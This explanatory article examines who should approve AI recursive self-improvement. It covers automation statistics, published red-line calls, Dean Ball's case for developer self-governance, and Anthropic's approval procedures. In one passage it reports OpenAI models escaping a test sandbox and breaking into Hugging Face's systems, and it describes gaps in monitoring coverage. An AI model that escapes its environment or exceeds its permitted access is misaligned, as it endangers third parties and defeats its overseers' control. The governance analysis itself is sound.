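# Who may authorize AI self-improvement: developers, national regulators or international bodies

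## AI self-improvement and who decides on it today

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, including their own successors. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the stronger case, in which each improved system makes the next improvement with little human direction. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained speculative for decades, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it now looks plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long stretches. AI companies are starting to pursue RSI, and many of the people involved are asking whether anyone should start it, and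 under what conditions.

The commonly proposed rule that AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval is incomplete unless it specifies which person or body must approve. The approver could be an engineer, a company's chief executive, a civil servant in a licensing office or a delegate to a treaty body. These people know different things and stand to gain or lose from different outcomes.

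### Routine assistance and the closed loop

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on emerging security risks, defines recursive self-improvement by two conditions. First, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code so that it becomes meaningfully more capable. Second, the improved version makes further improvements. Routine coding help meets neither condition. When an engineer asks a model for a script that sorts log files, the model does not become more capable, and the next request still comes from the engineer.

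Plenty of work falls in between. A model that selects or writes training data for its successor improves that successor, even if people start the next round. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think something like this is plausibly happening already, though they write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". The Institute for Security and Technology expects improvements to compound across models, tools and the software that coordinates many AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, running code and using tools), without a single breakthrough. There may therefore be no obvious time to ask for permission. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first in a series from the same institute, Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements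 call for stronger safeguards.

*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself"), a Chinese commentary published by Huxiu in 2026 after first running in the Economic Observer, divides AI self-improvement into five levels. The lowest is ordinary research assistance, which it says needs no extra restriction. Above that, in order, are automatic optimization towards a fixed goal, systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure, systems that carry out most of the research process, and full recursive self-improvement (RSI). By its standard, a full RSI system must find its own weaknesses, propose a remedy, carry it out, pass an independent evaluation and depend less on people with each round. The commentary classes every publicly known case as partial or weak RSI.

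Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls RSI a speculative concept and asks what exactly the "self" in it is. The question matters in practice because a whole system of staff, agents, code and chips improves in a laboratory today, and an approver has to know which part of it the permission covers.

The self-improvement loop deserves separate treatment because it could make AI capability grow faster than exponentially. Let x be the capability of AI systems. Under exponential growth, x rises at a constant proportional rate, so dx/dt = kx. If better systems also speed up the research that improves them, the growth rate itself rises with x, and the simplest such case is dx/dt = kx². Starting from x₀, that equation reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kx₀), which is where the word "singularity" comes from. Genewein and colleagues do not forecast infinite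 capability. In real systems, frictions such as limited resources usually bend the curve into an S long before that point, and nobody knows where they would set in for AI research. The difference still matters for approval, because a three-month review always holds back the same multiple of capability under exponential growth, while under the second equation each successive review of that length holds back a larger multiple.

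### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most detailed account from inside a company is *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company considers the figure conservative because some of the untraced lines also came from automatic tools.

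The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed, and the evidence on speed is weaker. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought hard about biases or about what the question meant, and METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents must also compare their current work with a way of working they no longer experience, and one employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months.

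Anthropic's tests of research work show which parts people still do. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't measure gains in real training. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week or so. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the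 result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A judging model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% result suggests progress, but the low win rate against strong moves is a fair reason to keep a person in charge of direction.

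Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

Anthropic's 80% is compatible with Google's finding that humans remain involved. If an engineer describes a change and Claude types all of it, Anthropic counts the code as AI-written. A high share of AI-written code also need not mean an equal gain in speed. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If agents did 80% of the work instantly, the other 20% would take as long as before, so the whole would go at most five times faster. Anthropic has already met this limit, as human review of code became a bottleneck there. Even so, Salvaggio reports that METR,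 in an assessment Anthropic commissioned, credits AI assistance with most of a recent acceleration at the company.

Other figures also suggest that automation is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. Udinmwen also reports the company's view that humans are "still central". Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, describe an outside evaluation in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

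### The decisions that need an approver

"Self-improvement" is too broad a thing to put in front of anyone for signature. What a company actually decides is more specific, and at least four of its decisions could need someone's authority:

- Starting a training run that an AI system has designed. An OpenAI employee quoted by Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as humans direct. The step beyond that is a run whose plan also comes from the AI system.
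- Putting a new model to work on AI research inside the company. This is a form of internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer before or without any public release. Anthropic's charts mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. A rule that begins at release would not touch the work a model does before then.
- Letting agents change training code without human review. At Anthropic an automated reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which leaves the other two thirds for someone else to find.
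- Scaling up such a programme with more agents, more chips or longer runs. Here the decision can look like a line in a budget. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than the computing bill for Anthropic's whole experiment on weak supervisors.

These decisions differ in what the approver can see. A training run has a plan, a cost and a starting date, so someone can examine it and refuse. Permission to skip code review is open-ended, because whoever grants it consents to changes that nobody has yet written. Scaling up may involve no new technique, so a reviewer who looks only for novelty would approve it. A law that required approval only for large training runs would let the company decide most of the items on the list.

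### Consent, consultation and notification

A body such as a regulator can have three levels of involvement in a company's decision. Consent means the company may not act until the body approves. Consultation means the company must hear the body's views but may go ahead over its objection. Notification means the company must only tell the body, either before or after acting. For example, suppose a company wants to use a new model in its own research. If it must first get a permit from a regulator, it needs the regulator's consent. If it must submit its plans and wait thirty days for comments, it is required to consult the regulator. If it only has to notify the regulator, an email on the morning of the launch would be enough.

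Proposals do not always make clear which of these they intend. Huxiu's scheme would require a special licence at the fourth of the five levels, which is consent, and prompt reporting of anomalies, which is notification. For full RSI, it calls for international joint assessment, which amounts to consent only if a bad assessment would stop the experiment. The scheme would also require humans to approve all major changes, but on its own this condition would allow the company's own staff to give that approval.

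There are four competing views on who may authorize AI self-improvement. The first leaves the decision to the developer, where an executive, a safety committee, a board or a trust would approve it. The second gives the decision to a licensing regulator, a public authority of one state or of the European Union, and makes the activity unlawful without a permit. The third requires the consent of an international body, which could refuse even if a national authority had agreed. The fourth holds that no one may authorize the activity yet, because no one can judge it safe.

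### Who decides now

As of December 2026, an AI developer decides for itself whether to use its newest model to work on the next one, unless a particular law or government intervention applies. It has no general duty to get consent from anyone outside the company.

Many developers bind themselves to some extent by publishing safety policies that name the risks they mean to control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose policies cover autonomous AI improvement. These policies usually set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a stated duty or review begins. Google has two for AI research, one for accelerating the work and one for automating it. In its November 2025 safety report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, it explained that the two abilities would probably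 appear together, but that either alone could raise some of the risks, including AI progress too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up. Google wrote these thresholds for itself, and such a threshold brings in an outside approver only if the company chooses to include one.

There are no agreed signals for when AI self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's August announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The institute has an initial grant of $875,000 to try to define such signals with developers, evaluators and government bodies.

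Anthropic has written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A single laboratory could stop immediately on its own authority, but in the company's view this would mainly change which laboratory leads. A more meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

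## Whom the published calls name as the approver

Since 2024, scientists, campaigners, laboratory employees and heads of government have published calls for limits on advanced AI. Six of these calls concern AI self-improvement or who should supervise it, and most leave open who would decide.

Chinese and Western scientists drafted the earliest of these calls, the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and on the second day they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials,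 who expressed enthusiasm.

Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They define a red line as an internationally agreed prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

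The other four texts date from the second half of 2026. Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway initiated *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published on 21 September. Three days later CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

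| Text | Authors | What it forbids or limits | Who may approve | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts | AI systems able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance" | A human, not further specified | National regulators, through registration; an international audit of national rules |
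| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | CeSIA and The Future Society | Nothing specific; governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | No one named | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", not further specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Nothing yet; the signers want tools for pacing automated AI development | No one named | No one named |
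| *A Call for Control*, 21 September 2026 | 22 national and European leaders at launch | Nothing on self-improvement; companies should test models before deployment | No one named | Independent evaluators; possibly an international institution |
| AI Safety Connect statement, 24 September 2026 | Three civil-society groups | RSI, "until it can be done safely" | Not stated outright; an independent authority would enforce requirements | Independent auditors, and an authority able to verify thresholds |
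| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Governments and AI companies | Nothing on self-improvement; models should meet safety standards throughout their life cycle | No one named; national authorities set or recognize the standards | National authorities and third-party evaluators |

### A human, but no particular office

The IDAIS scientists' first red line is that an AI system must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". They applied the same rule to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers a model that builds its successor.

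"Explicit" means that a company's failure to object does not count as approval. "Assistance" requires a person to take part in the work as well as approve it, so a process that ran by itself after one signature would break the rule. But "human" is unqualified, so any person can fill the role. An engineer on the night shift who starts a batch of research agents and helps set them up would meet both requirements.

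This may not have looked like a gap in 2024. The sentence limits what a machine can do alone, and the obvious danger is a system that copies itself to another server without anyone's knowledge. Any responsible person is a safeguard against that, since somebody then knows and can intervene. But when people apply the same words to a company that has decided to automate its own research, the human who approves may work for the company that wants the approval.

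Elsewhere in the statement, the scientists do give public bodies a role. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which would let them see the most advanced AI within their borders and curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those requirements. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. But registration only notifies governments, and the scientists never connect the "human approval" in their red line with the regulators in their enforcement plan. A reader could infer either that the regulator approves or that the company approves and the regulator checks afterwards.

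The campaign for the Global Call uses a similar phrase, "explicit human authorization", but not in the call that people signed. The call describes the dangers and urges governments to reach an agreement, but lists no specific red line. The phrase appears in the FAQ beneath the call on the campaign's website. There, in *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, CeSIA and The Future Society give as one example a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They attribute this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists.

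The organisers add that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed the call, but they did not accept a rule about self-improvement by signing.

The website's version also drops the word "assistance" from the Beijing version, so approval alone would be enough. It adds "significantly", which exempts routine tuning but requires someone to judge which improvements are significant, and it doesn't name who that would be either.

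CeSIA and The Future Society are more definite about enforcement. They expect a treaty, national bodies that license and audit advanced AI systems, and perhaps an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The licence could be the "explicit human authorization", but the organisers never say so.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay supporting the campaign, restates the rule as a ban on an AI system copying or improving itself "without human approval". It suggests that such a rule might be easier to define technically than a rule against seeking power, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is plausible for copying, since a model's files either are or are not on a second server. It is less plausible for approval, because two inspectors could agree on everything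 the AI system did and still disagree about whether the person who approved it had the authority to do so.

### Institutions enter the texts in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for an approval requirement or name who would operate the tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the petition as a request for an international framework capable of throttling AI development, which is more than its signers agreed to.

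The list of signers is more informative than the letter's wording. The letter had 1,224 names when Mowshowitz reprinted it, and the software blogger Simon Willison soon reported 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

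Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, but reports that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, recalled his company saying that decisions about the pace of progress should come from democratic processes rather than individual laboratories. So by the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies did not want to make the final decision themselves.

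The leaders behind *A Call for Control* came from the European Commission and 20 countries, which did not include the United States or China. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), an announcement in Finnish by the President of the Republic of Finland, the initiators say they aim to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control. The call itself says AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", again without specifying which humans.

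In practical terms, it asks for testing before deployment, common standards, and an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting would be a consultation, and the developer would not have to stop work while it took place. The leaders also ask UN members only to "explore" creating the institution. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the call as asking for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory, because the leaders list it among the things companies should write into their own safety protocols. A company that uses a new model only for its own research could also say that it has not yet deployed the model.

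The civil-society statement of 24 September addresses both problems. It objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on RSI, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, had already asked them to restrict. It calls on governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold. An independent authority would have the power to enforce regulation, and developers would have to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, "including for internal deployment". Auditors, rather than companies, would decide what to test and could publish their findings, so an employee's signature could not satisfy these requirements.

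AI Safety Connect and its partners do not name an approver. They say RSI should wait "until it can be done safely", but not who decides when that is. It is also unclear whether they mean one authority or two. The one that enforces regulation could be national, while the closing paragraph asks governments to negotiate international thresholds and an authority capable of verifying them. A body that verifies a threshold can report that a company has crossed it without having the power to refuse permission.

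In the Paris Call, governments and companies together named the national level of government. They committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The word "recognized" weakens this commitment considerably, since a national authority could recognize a standard that a company or an industry association wrote. Developers also promise mechanisms that can shut a model down during training and internal use, which is where self-improvement would happen, but the developers themselves would operate them. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but nothing obliges them to wait for a permit.

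Official copies of the Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organizations, and says it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. In the Canadian copy, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch copies add verification. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, which had helped to launch the Global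 Call, said that the declaration lacked teeth.

Between March 2024 and November 2026, the drafters moved from requiring approval by an unspecified human towards naming public institutions, but they dropped the prohibition on unapproved self-improvement as they did so. The Beijing scientists called for that prohibition without saying which office should give approval, while the Paris signatories named an office but did not mention self-improvement. Only the civil-society statement includes both a limit on RSI and an independent authority, and its list of signatories on 28 September included no government or frontier developer.

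### Why drafters leave the approver open

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser of the Global Call, gave the fullest explanation of any organiser when he answered critics in an online discussion after the launch. He wrote that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The team wanted the broadest and most influential coalition it could build. It also left out the word "extinction" because it expected the word to keep most heads of state and organizations from signing.

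The later record loosely fits his account. More than 90 organizations have signed the Global Call, which contains no red line. The more specific statement on RSI had been signed by 22 organizations and nine individuals four days after publication. Four days is a short time to collect signatures, so the comparison proves little by itself.

Segerie also gave disagreement as a reason. Even the core team was unsure how to word particular red lines, and he thought some of the proposed wordings were worse than nothing. Naming an approver would have added a diplomatic dispute to the technical one. When the UN Security Council discussed AI that same week, almost all the countries favoured red lines of some kind, by his account, but the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. A call that gave an international body the power of consent would have conflicted with the US position.

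The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* differed just as much among themselves, as the comments Mowshowitz collected show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. All three could sign a request for tools, but it is hard to imagine them all signing a sentence about an approver. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic, complained that "emerging risks" could mean present-day security failures to readers and the end of humanity to signers. Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and that he thought this was right.

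Speed influenced the governments' call. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Støre invited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message and that Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." A prime minister can agree in ten minutes that people should control AI, but lawyers, several ministries and probably a parliament would have to consider whether a foreign or international official may halt a company in their own country.

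Haste explains less about the Global Call, which took months to agree on even though it contained no red lines. Segerie recalled that some of the team expected to finish it within ten days of the French AI summit, and that even his own more cautious estimate was too short by an order of magnitude. He was also defending the absence of red lines in general, and the statements themselves do not explain why the drafters left out the approver in particular.

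### The rubber stamp, and the reply that a call is only a beginning

A company could satisfy a requirement of "human approval" with a rubber stamp. If agents propose 200 changes to its training code each day and one employee must approve them all, an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each change, and the employee's manager wants the work finished. Every change then has explicit human authorization, but the research hardly slows and nobody has examined it properly. The company could truthfully announce that it respects the red line. In that respect, the vague rule could be worse than no rule, because the public would believe that a check existed.

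The requirement would still forbid a system from changing itself with no person involved, and it would put the approver's name on record in case something went wrong. The Beijing wording also requires human assistance, which would keep people involved in the work. But none of this would let anyone outside the company refuse permission.

Segerie offered his critics two examples of red lines with different judges, which shows how much remains undecided. He cited OpenAI's safety policy as a source of red lines that are potentially already operational. Under that policy, if a model can fully automate AI research, OpenAI must halt further development until "we have specified safeguards and security controls" that meet its standard for critical risks. "We" is OpenAI, so the company itself decides when it may resume. In the same reply, he suggested a ban on deploying any system with a non-trivial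 probability of killing everyone, where a panel of experts chosen by an international institution would determine the probability.

Segerie responds to the criticism that the call is vague by saying that it was a first step, and that the second is to find the best red lines. He thinks the exact wording has to come out of a dedicated negotiation. A technical body could then turn the agreed lines into measurable thresholds and revise them as the science changes, so the treaty would not need every detail. He compares this with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators use a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. The precise number is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone knows when a design fails to meet it. He also thought the publicity, about 300 mentions in the media, was worth having even if the policy never came about.

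This is a reasonable defence of a call in its first months. Nobody expects a petition to contain a licensing procedure, and requiring one would probably have produced a better text with far fewer signatures. There is also some evidence that the second step was real. By their own account, CeSIA and The Future Society held six workshops in five countries in the half-year after the launch. They also want the parties to any future treaty to establish an independent body to oversee it. A year after the launch, the same two groups signed a statement proposing a definite limit on RSI and an independent authority to enforce it.

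The reply gets weaker as time passes. One critic predicted "confusion and conflict" once people discovered what they had signed, and Segerie conceded that the critic might be right and that the negotiations could be painful. The Global Call gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement, but in late September of that year its organisers were still asking them to open negotiations.

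## The case for leaving the decision to the developer

As long as no law or treaty names an approver, the developer decides by default. Some people argue that this is the best arrangement available for now because the developer has the information and technical skill, can stop a run the same day and is liable for its mistakes. They add that officials do not yet know enough to write a sound rule.

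Dean Ball made this case in February 2026 in a two-part essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Parts I and II)*, in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball had advised the White House on AI policy in 2025 and had joined OpenAI by July 2026. He thinks automated AI research could be harmful. He writes that it has already begun, "almost entirely behind closed doors", and that it could lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years of starting in earnest.

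### Why officials could not yet write the rule

Ball is cautious about rules mainly because nobody knows how much automation will speed up AI progress. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, most of whom look for small efficiency gains within existing methods. Human researchers currently achieve gains of about 400% a year, a figure Ball takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If AI agents multiplied the research staff by ten and the gains grew in proportion, the figure would be 4,000%. If people have already found most of the practical improvements, it might be 800%, or only 480%. An official writing a licensing rule today would have to guess how large the increase will be.

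Ball listed what American law lacked at the time: safety and security standards for frontier models, cybersecurity rules for the laboratories, testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and specific limits on what a laboratory may do with the products of recursive self-improvement. He still opposed introducing such standards. He doubted that officials could design any of them well, and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable. He therefore called trusting the laboratories "the best option on the table".

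Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how the company handles catastrophic risks, includes a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic redefined the threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, admitting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If Anthropic's own specialists needed three attempts in five months, a legislature would probably have done no better, and it would have found its mistakes harder to correct. However, legislatures often leave technical definitions to an agency that can revise them without a new law. Ball's argument is stronger against fixed standards in a statute than against a regulator who examines each case.

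A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, but it may still not know enough to judge the model with confidence. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic had this difficulty even with the model, the test results and staff who used the model every day, and an outsider would have known less.

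### Stopping within hours, and paying for mistakes

The evidence on speed comes mostly from OpenAI. In July 2026, its models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

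A developer can stop its own work faster than any licensing office could gather the facts and issue an order. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company's safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November, the company could halt the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

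OpenAI can also publish a finding quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

These examples show that a developer should be free to stop without asking anyone, but they are weaker evidence that it should be free to start without asking, because a planned training run rarely has to begin within the hour. Competitors keep working while a developer waits, but OpenAI accepted that disadvantage voluntarily when it held back its largest run. The break-in also shows the limits of inside knowledge. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It extended the coverage after the incident, which takes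 computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

Liability gives the developer a reason to use its knowledge well. A company that causes damage may have to pay for it, and Ball notes that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Within a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project accused the company of breaking that law and suggested that it could owe millions of dollars in fines. But liability deters less as the possible harm grows. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Damages on that scale could exceed everything a company owns, and the prospect of owing more than it can pay does not deter it further.

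### Auditors instead of licences

Ball does not want the public to take developers at their word. He sees two limitations in SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, which both cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The first is that developers choose their own safeguards, which he partly welcomes because nobody knows yet which safeguards are best. The second, which he considers more serious, is that the laws provide no way to check that developers keep the promises in their policies.

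Ball's remedy is private verification, modelled on financial auditing. In the United States, private auditors inspect companies' accounts using standards that a private non-profit writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. Similarly, expert bodies outside government would check whether a laboratory keeps its public promises on safety and security, and report both publicly and privately. They could also advise the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. Federal agencies rather than states would oversee them.

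The scheme would not strictly require a new law, because an insurer could agree to cover a laboratory's liability only if the laboratory hired a verifier and passed its checks. Ball thinks private bodies would recruit experts and adopt technology more easily than government offices. He says the scheme could fail if the checks became too expensive for new companies, the industry captured the verifiers, the verifiers lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, or the process turned into paperwork. He discloses that he advised a non-profit that works on AI verification, without pay, and held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

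An auditor of this kind could only check whether a laboratory had followed its own policy. If the policy allowed the chief executive to put a thousand agents to work on the next model, the auditor could not object. An insurer could withdraw its cover, which would give the laboratory a strong financial incentive to stop, but the laboratory could go ahead uninsured unless a law required insurance. Ball's scheme therefore leaves the decision with the developer and makes it more visible. It would work best where the developer's policy contains demanding promises, because the auditor checks whether the developer has kept them.

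### Opposition to licensing in government and industry

Other opponents of licensing give more weight to competition. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. He also suspected that established companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from newcomers. Three months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. He had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023.

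The point about newcomers is hard to dismiss, since a large company can afford a compliance department and a start-up often cannot. It matters less for recursive self-improvement, which needs so much computing power that few companies could attempt it. A regulator could limit licensing to those few. The point about leadership depends on what rivals do, and it applies equally to a developer that restrains itself.

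By late 2026 the largest developers, like many of their employees, were no longer asking to decide alone. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and for government help in pacing development. This falls short of licensing, because the institutions could evaluate a model without deciding whether it may be deployed.

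### How Anthropic approves its own work

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (8 July 2026) centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. An internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included.

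The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company also usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead. They send the report, the internal feedback and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made that decision.

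In the ordinary case, the board and the trust are only notified. But if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, both must approve the report, so either could block it. For example, Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own expose the world to a high level of risk, but want to continue because its competitors would create most of that risk anyway. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role.

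The policy also requires Anthropic to brief the trust regularly, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board needs only to consult the trust before approving them.

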